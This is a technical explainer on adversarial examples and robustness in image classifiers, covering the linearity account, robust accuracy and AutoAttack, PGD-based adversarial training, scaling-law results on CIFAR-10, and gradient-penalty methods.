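# Training neural networks to ignore small input changes: adversarial training, smoothness and robustness

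## Small adversarial perturbations and what it means to ignore them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts no viewer would notice, and a neural network that labeled the original correctly gives the altered version a different label, often with high confidence. This is a security problem because people have reasons to fool spam filters, malware detectors and image screening systems. Adversarial examples also interest researchers who aren't concerned with attackers, because the worst input near a given one shows how badly a model can fail there.

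One response is to train the network so that small input changes have little effect. Some methods train on altered inputs, some penalise the network for reacting sharply to input changes, and others keep the outputs or internal activations stable as the input changes. These goals sound alike and are mathematically connected, but they differ, and telling them apart takes some definitions and a worked example.

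### How the problem came to light

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep learning. By 2004 researchers had noted that spammers could beat simple spam filters by adding harmless words to their messages. Neural networks turned out to be vulnerable to surprisingly small changes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel in its valid range. An exact search is too hard, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimiser. On every network they studied, including the well-known image classifier AlexNet, they found a misclassified copy of each image that was hard to tell from the original by eye. They named these copies adversarial examples.

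The changes also fooled other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in half and trained networks on each half. They built adversarial images against one network and scaled the changes up to a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. A network with a different architecture trained on the same half got 98% of these images wrong, and a network trained on the other half got 43% wrong. Random noise of the same strength caused errors on fewer than 3% of images.

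Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, in which tiny changes to many inputs add up. Researchers had earlier guessed that the cause was overfitting or the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. The paper also introduced the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes little compute. It computes how the loss responds to each pixel and moves every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the loss. With a step of 0.25 on MNIST, the attack gave a shallow classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A step of 0.25 is visible, but MNIST digits are almost pure black and white and people still read them easily.

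Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give a geometric account in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They estimate that the images a standard network confidently assigns to one class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour image, compared with about 20 for natural photographs of that class. A region that extends across nearly all the dimensions passes close to every other image. The linear account is still the easiest to check by hand, and it explains most of the terms used below.

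### The classifier, the ball and the attacker

The input is a vector x of d numbers. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, d is 3,072 (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, scaled to lie between 0 and 1). The network turns x into a vector of hidden activations, the representation φ(x), and uses it to compute a list of logits, one score z_k for each class k. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit, and the margin is the gap between that logit and the second highest. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. This loss is near zero when p_y is close to 1 and grows without limit as p_y falls towards zero.

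An attacker adds a perturbation δ to x. To say that δ is small, one needs a norm, meaning a way to measure its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input number, and the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size the attacker may use, and the norm ball is the set of all inputs within reach:

B(x, ε) = { x + δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

For CIFAR-10 the usual budget is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so the attacker may shift every value by up to eight levels. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should ignore changes below 1/255 because storing the image erases them. That argument does not cover shifts as large as eight levels, and the case for ignoring those is more practical. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of robust models, takes its budgets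 from earlier work, where they were chosen so that the true label should stay the same for every change within the budget.

The ball is convenient but does not model human vision. Sliding a photograph sideways by one pixel changes many pixel values by far more than 8/255, yet a viewer would hardly notice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the choice of norm and radius as part of the modelling assumption. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the ℓp setting highly limited but defend its use because it is precise enough to test and because a model that fails inside these balls will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too.

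A full threat model also states what the attacker wants and knows. An untargeted attacker wants any wrong label, while a targeted one wants a particular label. A white-box attacker knows the model and all its parameters. A black-box attacker does not, but may be able to query the model and see its answers. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box testing because a defence should not depend on keeping its workings secret, which is also why cryptographers publish their algorithms. Robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but not the reverse.

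### Why many tiny changes add up

Take a linear classifier that computes a score w·x and picks one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Suppose it has 3,072 inputs, as for CIFAR-10, and every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker with ℓ∞ budget 8/255 wants to raise the score as far as possible. The inputs contribute separately, so the best move is to raise each input by ε where its weight is positive and lower it by ε where its weight is negative. Each input then adds only about 0.0003 to the score. But all 3,072 contributions have the same sign, and their sum is ε times ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights:

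w·δ = ε‖w‖₁ = (8/255) × 30.72 ≈ 0.96

Now move every input by the same ε, but choose each direction by tossing a coin. Most of the contributions cancel. The average shift is zero, and the typical (root-mean-square) shift is

ε‖w‖₂ = (8/255) × 0.01 × √3072 ≈ 0.017

Both perturbations move every input by ε, so they are the same size in any ℓp norm. But the worst-case perturbation shifts the score √3072, or about 55, times as far as the random one typically does. If the score starts at 0.5, the worst-case perturbation, with its signs reversed to push the score down, easily flips the class. The random one would need a fluctuation of almost 29 standard deviations to do so.

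More inputs make this worse because, with weights of a fixed average size, the worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random shift grows only with its square root. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved a related result for ℓ2 distances in *Robustness of classifiers*. For a linear classifier in d dimensions, a perturbation in a random direction must, with high probability, be on the order of √d times as long as the shortest adversarial one to change the class. The same scaling holds for nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries have low enough curvature. If an attacker can search only a random subspace of m dimensions, they found that the factor is about √(d/m), so an attacker searching a subspace with one hundredth of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about 10 times as long as the shortest adversarial one.

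Tolerance of random noise is weak evidence that a network can withstand an attacker. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, which left them hardly readable, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Training on noise did little to help. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, the fast gradient sign method still produced an error rate of 86.2%, compared with 89.4% without noise training. Random testing can also miss rare faults. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion.

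In a deep network the Jacobian plays the part of w. It is the matrix J(x) of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and for small δ the logits move by roughly J(x)δ. The approximation can break down before δ reaches the edge of the ball, because the Jacobian itself changes from point to point. The Lipschitz constant gives a bound that needs no approximation. It is the smallest L for which

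‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

holds, either over all inputs (the global constant) or over those near one input (the local constant). Its value depends on the norm. For the linear score above it is 30.72 when ℓ∞ measures the input change and about 0.55 when ℓ2 does.

Szegedy and colleagues bounded AlexNet's Lipschitz constant layer by layer, since the constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' own constants. Their bounds for its eight weight layers range from 2.75 to 11, and multiplying them gives roughly 790,000. A small enough bound would rule out adversarial examples. A bound this large guarantees nothing useful, but it does not prove that adversarial examples exist.

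### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share for which it classifies every point in the surrounding norm ball correctly, so one misclassified point makes the input count as a failure. The corresponding worst-case loss is the highest value of L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ within the budget. Its average over the data measures how badly the model can do under attack.

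Nobody can check every point in a 3,072-dimensional ball. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy over ℓp balls is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means no known efficient method always works. Researchers instead attack the model and count the inputs it still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that input, but a better attack might succeed where this one failed, so the result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a proof, called a certificate, that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction.

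The usual upper bound comes from AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, assembled from four attacks:

- Two are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which raises the loss in small steps and returns to the ball after each one. Both set their own step sizes. One uses the cross-entropy loss and the other a ratio of logit gaps, which stays the same if someone multiplies every logit by a constant.
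- FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an input as lost if any of them succeeds. Combining them matters because they succeed on different inputs. Against one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 2018, the best single attack reduced robust accuracy to 44.28%, and all four together reduced it to 44.04%. Croce and Hein retested 49 published models with AutoAttack. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

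On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 in April 2026, an ordinarily trained network had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The top entry had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The runner-up had higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but another attack reduced it to 73.10%.

Typical robust models score much lower than the best ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the scores of 186 robust models. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10, in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

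| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

Each of these figures gives robust accuracy at one perturbation budget, ε. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy when ε is zero and falls as ε grows, and which of two models has the higher robust accuracy can depend on ε. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found that moving away from the standard ℓ2 budget shifted 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in the ranking. They also built new sets of attacks that matched or beat AutoAttack on most of the 13 defences they held out for testing. We still can't tell from a high score alone whether the defence is strong or the attack is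 weak. In some models, the attack fails because the gradients are misleading, a fault known as gradient masking.

### Four things "invariance" can mean

People often call a robust network "invariant" to small perturbations. "Invariant" can mean at least four different conditions, each of which must hold for every perturbation δ in the ball.

| What the condition concerns | Condition | Does a constant classifier meet it? |
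|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | The highest logit at x + δ belongs to the same class as at x | Yes |
| Output distribution | p(x + δ) = p(x) | Yes |
| Representation | φ(x + δ) = φ(x) | Yes |
| Loss | L(f(x + δ), y) stays low | No |

If a perturbation leaves the representation φ unchanged, the output probabilities stay the same, and so does the predicted class. The converses are false. Two different representations can produce the same probabilities, and in a two-class problem the probability of the predicted class can fall from 0.99 to 0.51 without changing the class. In practice, training keeps the representation and probabilities only approximately constant, and a small change in φ can still flip the prediction if the margin is small or the later layers amplify the change. This is one reason Lipschitz constants matter.

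Low loss is the only one of these conditions that depends on the correct label y. If the cross-entropy loss stays below ln 2, about 0.69, throughout the ball, then the correct class has more than half the probability at every point. The prediction is then correct and constant across the ball, though the representation may still change considerably.

The constant classifier in the last column shows the difference. Its hidden layers produce the same vector for every input, so it labels every picture "cat". Its Jacobian is zero everywhere, and its Lipschitz constant is zero. No attacker, whatever the budget, can change its predicted class, its probabilities or its representation. But it is useless, because on CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, its clean accuracy and robust accuracy are both 10%. Its average loss is at least ln 10 (about 2.3), which it gets by assigning equal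 probability to every class.

A consistency penalty is a training term that penalizes any difference between the network's outputs for an input and for its perturbed copy. A constant classifier, which gives every input the same output, brings this penalty to its minimum of zero. The objective therefore needs another term that rewards telling inputs apart, usually a loss on labelled data. The balance between the two terms determines how much accuracy the network gives up for stability.

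Robust accuracy avoids this loophole by checking predictions against a correct answer, but that answer is the one for the original input. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) therefore describes robust accuracy as a measure of "stability rather than correctness". If the ball contains an input whose correct answer is different, the model must get that input wrong to be counted as robust, a failure known as excessive invariance.

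## Adversarial training: minimising the worst-case loss

Ordinary training looks for weights that make a network's average loss small on the training inputs. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small. With θ for the weights, f_θ for the network and E for an average over labelled examples, the objective is

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation in the ball that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the inputs the attacker produces. A constant classifier has a high loss on these inputs, so the objective needs no extra term to rule it out.

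Min-max problems like this one go back to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in the 1930s and 1940s. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used the formula to describe attacks and defences in one framework. Many earlier defences had targeted particular attacks, whereas a low worst-case loss means that the loss is low for every perturbation in the ball.

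For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact answer. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and let the loss be log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). The worst ℓ∞ perturbation moves the score by ε‖w‖₁ towards the wrong side, so the worst-case loss is

log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁))

In the 3,072-input example above, an input with a score of 0.5 on the correct side has a loss of 0.47. The worst perturbation moves the score by 0.96 and raises the loss to 0.95. Deep networks have no formula for the worst perturbation, so adversarial training has to search for a bad one.

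### One training step

The usual search is PGD. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a common setup for CIFAR-10: a budget ε of 8/255, a step size α of 2/255 and ten steps. A basic version of one training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and give each one a random starting perturbation δ inside the ball.
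2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbed image. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move each colour value by α in that direction.
3. Project δ back into the ball if it has left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until ten moves are complete.
5. Hold the final δ fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at x + δ, and update the weights.

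Steps 2 and 3 together are

δ ← proj( δ + α · sign(∇_x L(f_θ(x + δ), y)) )

Each move is a small fast gradient sign step. In the ℓ∞ norm, projection means clipping each entry of δ to between −ε and ε. Suppose one colour value starts 3 levels above its original and its gradient stays positive for three moves. It moves to +5, then +7, then +9, and clipping returns it to +8. It may later move back down if its gradient turns negative as the other pixels change. The ball is 16 levels wide, so ten moves of two levels are enough to cross it from any starting point.

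The search starts at a random point, so it follows a different path each time the same image comes up in training. Mądry and colleagues therefore saw no benefit in restarting it several times per batch. Taking one large step would take much less computation than taking ten small ones, but networks trained that way can lose much of their accuracy under stronger attacks.

Most of the compute goes into the search. Bartoldson and colleagues counted it in units of one forward pass, or one evaluation of the network. An ordinary training step takes about three units, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass that computes the weight gradients. Each PGD step takes about two, because it needs gradients for the image but not for the weights, so ten steps take 20. Their recipe also uses TRADES, a loss that compares the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, which adds seven. The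 total is 27 units, nine times as many as an ordinary step. By the same count, the basic version above takes 23 units, a little under eight times as many as an ordinary step.

### Why the gradient at the worst input is the right one

Step 5 treats δ as a constant, although δ depends on the weights: if the weights change, so does the worst perturbation. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, justifies ignoring this dependence. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss at x + δ, and φ(θ) for its maximum over the ball. If g has a gradient in θ that varies continuously with θ and δ, and exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

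∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*)

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) gives the practical reading: solve the inner problem, then backpropagate through the solution.

This works because δ* already maximises the loss within the ball. A small change to the weights changes the loss at δ* and also shifts the worst perturbation slightly, but that shift has no first-order effect on the loss. The gradient therefore depends only on how the loss changes with δ* held fixed.

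We can check this with the linear classifier. Differentiating −y w·x + ε‖w‖₁ with respect to w gives −yx + ε sign(w). Holding the worst perturbation fixed at δ* = −yε sign(w) and differentiating −y w·(x + δ*) gives the same gradient.

If several perturbations tie for the maximum, Danskin's theorem gives only the rate at which φ changes in a chosen direction h. This rate is the largest value of h·∇_θ g(θ, δ) among the tied perturbations. A small step is therefore sure to reduce the worst-case loss if it reduces the loss at every tied perturbation. Mądry and colleagues stated a corollary that a small step against the gradient at any one maximiser would reduce the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient wasn't zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that the corollary is false.

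In *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher gives a counterexample to the corollary. Let θ be a single number, let δ range from −1 to 1, and let g = θδ. The attacker can raise g to at most φ(θ) = |θ|, which is smallest at θ = 0. There, g is zero for every δ, so every δ is a maximiser. If the search returns δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, so a gradient descent step of any size moves θ below zero and increases |θ|. The corollary's proof shows that φ increases in the direction of the gradient, but then relies on φ decreasing in the opposite direction, which doesn't follow at a kink like the one in |θ| at zero.

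Exact ties may be rare in real networks, but near ties seem to be common. Cevher shows that searches from different starting points end at clearly different perturbations with almost the same loss. A weight update of realistic size could reduce the loss at one of these and raise it at another. Latorre and colleagues designed an update that accounts for several maximisers. On CIFAR-10, it increased robustness faster than the PGD baseline early in training and was more stable. But ordinary PGD training did better on networks with the standard ReLU activations and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why.

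### When the search finds only a local maximum

PGD climbs to a local maximum, and there may be a higher one elsewhere in the ball. The loss it finds is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Unlike an upper bound, a lower bound does not limit how high the worst-case loss can be, so training could in principle reduce the loss at the points PGD finds and leave worse ones untouched.

Mądry and colleagues offered a partial defence. A local maximum is the highest point of some smaller region within the ball, so Danskin's theorem applies to an attacker confined to that region, and the update makes progress against that weaker attacker. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) is more cautious, noting that the weight update can be misleading if the search result is far from the true maximum. In practice, people usually stop the search after a few steps anyway.

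The main evidence that PGD searches well enough comes from experiments in which Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The maxima were nearly as far apart as random points in the ball, so the runs hadn't all reached the same peak. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist, and random restarts are a poor way to find a very narrow peak.

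High cross-entropy is also an imperfect target for an attacker who wants a wrong answer, because the loss can rise considerably while the prediction stays correct. Suppose one perturbation lowers the correct class's probability to 0.30 and spreads the rest evenly over nine other classes. The prediction is still correct, with a loss of 1.20. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and a single rival 0.51, which makes the prediction wrong. Its loss is only 0.71, so an attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the first perturbation.

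Cevher, Robey, Latorre and others proposed that the attacker and the defender use different objectives. For each wrong class, the attacker searches for the perturbation that raises that class's logit furthest above the correct one, then keeps the most successful of these perturbations. The defender trains on that perturbation with the usual cross-entropy loss. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, this avoided robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls late in training. However, the attacker must run nine searches per image instead of one.

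Even with a perfect inner search, adversarial training may not converge. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) modelled training as a game in which the attacker and classifier take turns playing their best response to each other. They proved that convergence can fail even for a linear classifier on simple data. The game has a unique equilibrium, at which the classifier is robust, but taking turns may not reach it.

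### The first results, in 2017

Despite these gaps in the theory, adversarial training worked much better than ordinary training in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues. For MNIST, they used a budget of 0.3 and a 40-step search. The trained network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 89.3% under their strongest attack, which took 100 PGD steps from each of 20 starting points.

CIFAR-10 was harder. The experiments used a residual network and a version with layers ten times as wide. Both were trained with seven PGD steps per update and a perturbation limit of 8/255, then attacked with 20 PGD steps.

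| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Ordinary | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Wide | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Adversarial training lowered the narrow network's clean accuracy by 13 points and the wide one's by 8. On MNIST, the smallest networks trained with PGD gave every digit the same label, although they reached good accuracy with ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues explained that a boundary separating whole balls around the examples has to be more complicated than one separating only the examples, so the network needs more capacity.

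The MNIST network was small enough to inspect. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. Together with the activation function, each filter acted as a threshold that set faint pixel values to zero. This suits MNIST, where pixels are almost all black or white, but photographs have no such gap between light and dark. Mądry and colleagues also built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled it on every test image.

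The CIFAR-10 result has held up well. RobustBench lists the model's accuracy under AutoAttack as 44.04%, less than two points below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured with PGD three years before AutoAttack existed. For this network, at least, PGD seems to have come close to the worst case that later attacks found.

### How far scale takes it

Later gains came largely from bigger networks and more training images. The table shows the best RobustBench entry from each year the CIFAR-10 record rose, measured by best known robust accuracy.

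| Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images beyond the CIFAR-10 training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | None |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | Additional real images |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | Additional real images |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% | Additional real images |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic |

The 2024 entry comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who tested whether more scale would eventually solve the problem. Over 238 training runs, they varied the size of the network and the number and quality of the training images. They used wide residual networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters. The images came from generative models trained to produce pictures like those in CIFAR-10, in datasets of 5 million to 100 million. Nearly all the images appeared only once in a run, so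 a larger dataset meant more new examples.

They measured image quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better, and zero means that the statistics match exactly. Their seven sources ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. They then fitted several formulas for the loss, including this one:

loss = A/N^p + B′/D^q + E′

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and dataset. Image quality affects the loss through B′ = B(1 + FID)^u and E′ = E(1 + FID)^v, so worse images, which have a higher FID, increase both the remaining loss and the amount of data needed to get close to it. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the runs.

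The formula predicted the results on two image sources left out of the fit. It did poorly when the fit included the lowest-quality source, so the researchers also fitted a more flexible formula that could handle all seven sources. The two formulas largely agreed.

Researchers can use such a law to decide how to allocate compute. With good synthetic images, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for roughly 3.0 times as many parameters and 3.3 times as many images. By this standard, the previous leading approach had used too large a network and too few images. With the same training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% robust accuracy with a network of 79 million parameters, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network of 267 million.

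The paper's largest run processed 500 million training images, counting repeats, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones. It took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations and produced the model that scored 73.71%, which the paper rounds to 74%.

The same law also predicts that E′ would not fall to zero even with perfect synthetic images. The two formulas give limits of 0.48 and 0.52, and converting loss to accuracy gives a plateau near 90%. Progress towards the plateau is very slow. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

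That is around a billion times the compute of their largest run, so we should have little confidence in the exact figure. Nobody has trained on images with an FID of zero, and a better architecture or training method would change the constants. The estimate is better evidence that using more compute with the 2024 recipe was not a practical way to reach human-level robustness.

### Why the limit might be below 100%

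The predicted plateau could come from a flaw in the formula, or from attacked images that have no right answer. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team classified the attacked versions and then the clean ones, rating their confidence each time. GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, classified the attacked versions too.

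On average, the three people correctly classified about 64% of the attacked images that the network got wrong. If they also classified correctly all 7,371 images that the network got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau. GPT-4 correctly classified 44.12% of the images that the network got wrong, which would give it an overall accuracy of 85.31% on the same assumption.

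The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The attack made 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, invalid by that rule. Some had become too ambiguous to recognise. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

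The paper's main estimate, that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels, comes from the human error rate and is probably a little high. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and the same people also mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions of these difficult images, so the attack can't explain all of their errors. The study was also very small, and its participants were members of the research team. The attack was aimed at this particular network, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones, so attacks on a more robust network might produce a different share of invalid images.

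Still, a few participants are enough to show that changes within the benchmark's budget of 8/255 sometimes alter what a picture appears to show, even though the budget is meant to preserve the true label. To get a perfect score, a model would have to ignore these changes too, which would be excessive invariance.

### Where the records stand

In April 2026, the 2024 network was still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The runner-up was the same network with MeanSparse, a method that changes how a trained network processes its activations. MeanSparse raised the network's AutoAttack score, but the gain disappeared under an attack adapted to that change. MeanSparse had also appeared to raise the 2023 record holder's score from 71.07% to 72.08%, but an adapted attack reduced it to 68.94%.

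The lack of a new record doesn't prove that progress has stopped, because researchers may have stopped submitting models to RobustBench. The CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel collected from it for a July 2026 paper include none published after 2024. On ImageNet, where the budget is 4/255, the best robust accuracy in mid-2024 was just under 60%, and transformers led the list. The ten most robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's collection average 77.94% clean accuracy.

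*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested other kinds of attack on 36 image models, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks included geometric patterns laid over the picture, added objects, image corruptions and changes of artistic style. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a fall of 3.2 percentage points in the attacks' average success rate, compared with 13.4 points for a tenfold increase in model size. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so these two effects overlap.

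Zimmerli and colleagues also found that careful data selection could matter more than quantity. The model with the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%, came from DINOv2, a family of models trained on curated images without labels. Some models trained on far larger but less curated collections did worse. But these attacks had no norm limit and didn't use the model's gradients to search for the worst case, so the results don't show whether the CIFAR-10 plateau would change.

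Salvatore and colleagues studied norm-bounded robustness in 18 networks and found that the more robust a network was, the fewer dimensions its high-confidence regions tended to cover. Even the most robust networks confidently classified vastly more images as members of a class than people would. In those networks, only the classes whose regions covered the fewest dimensions began to match human perception. Salvatore and colleagues argue that robustness will remain out of reach until these regions shrink to roughly the human scale. A correlation across 18 networks can't establish that, but their claim fits with Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that robustness improves slowly as compute is added.

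## Smoothness penalties on gradients and curvature

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into searching for a bad perturbation. If the loss were a linear function of the input throughout the norm ball, a formula would give the worst-case increase in loss, and training could add that increase to the ordinary loss as a penalty instead of searching. This idea is older than the term "adversarial example", but it works only to the extent that the loss is close to linear. Later methods therefore penalise curvature as well as the size of the gradient.

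### From the worst case to a gradient penalty

Write g for the input gradient ∇_x L, which lists how fast the loss changes with each input number. For a small perturbation,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

An attacker with budget ε wants g·δ to be as large as possible. The largest value is ε‖g‖_*, where ‖g‖_* is the dual norm of g, defined as the highest value of g·v over all vectors v of size at most 1 in the attacker's norm. To first order, then,

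max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖_*

If the attacker's norm is ℓp, the dual norm is ℓq, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

| Attacker's norm | Best move against a linear loss | Matching penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Shift every input by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign | ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries (ℓ1) |
| ℓ2 | Move a distance ε along the gradient | ε times the gradient's Euclidean length (ℓ2) |
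| ℓ1 | Spend the whole budget on the input with the largest gradient entry | ε times the largest absolute entry (ℓ∞) |

The earlier linear classifier with 3,072 inputs provides a check on the formula. At a score of 0.5, the loss is 0.47 and the ℓ1 norm of its gradient is about 11.6, so for ε = 8/255 the formula gives a worst-case loss of 0.84. The exact value is 0.95. The formula's estimate is too low because the loss rises faster as the score falls, even though the score is linear in the input.

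*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) used this approximation to connect two existing training methods. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained networks on the average of the clean loss and the loss after a fast gradient sign attack. To first order, this average equals the clean loss plus (ε/2)‖g‖₁. With an ℓ2 attack, the added term is instead (ε/2)‖g‖₂. The paper identifies this penalty with double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in the early 1990s to help networks generalise. The method is called double backpropagation because one backward pass finds the input gradient and a second finds how the weights affect its size. Contractive autoencoders apply a similar penalty to hidden features instead of the loss.

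Training on random noise also amounts to a penalty, but a much weaker one. Take a linear model with squared error ½(w·x − y)² and shift every input by +ε or −ε at random. The shifts average to zero, so the term that is linear in δ disappears. What remains is an average increase of

½ε²‖w‖₂²

This penalty is proportional to ε² instead of ε and contains the squared ℓ2 norm of the gradient of the model's output. With the same 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, it is about 0.00015. If the model's error is 0.5 before the perturbation, the worst-case perturbation raises the loss by 0.95, more than 6,000 times as much. For deep networks, Bishop showed in 1995 that training with small random noise is equivalent to Tikhonov regularisation, which for squared error penalises the squared entries of the Jacobian. The penalty's tiny size helps explain why training on noisy digits did so little against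 the fast gradient sign method.

The gradient's size also depends on the number of inputs. Standard initialisation gives each weight a variance of 1/d, where d is the number of inputs to the neuron, so a typical weight has size 1/√d. The ℓ1 norm of d such weights is therefore proportional to √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the same growth for a wide class of deep ReLU networks at initialisation, almost regardless of architecture. By this rule, a network for 224 × 224 colour photographs starts with an ℓ1 gradient norm about seven times that of a network for CIFAR-10 images. In their experiments the dependence on d persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, though strong regularisation weakened it.

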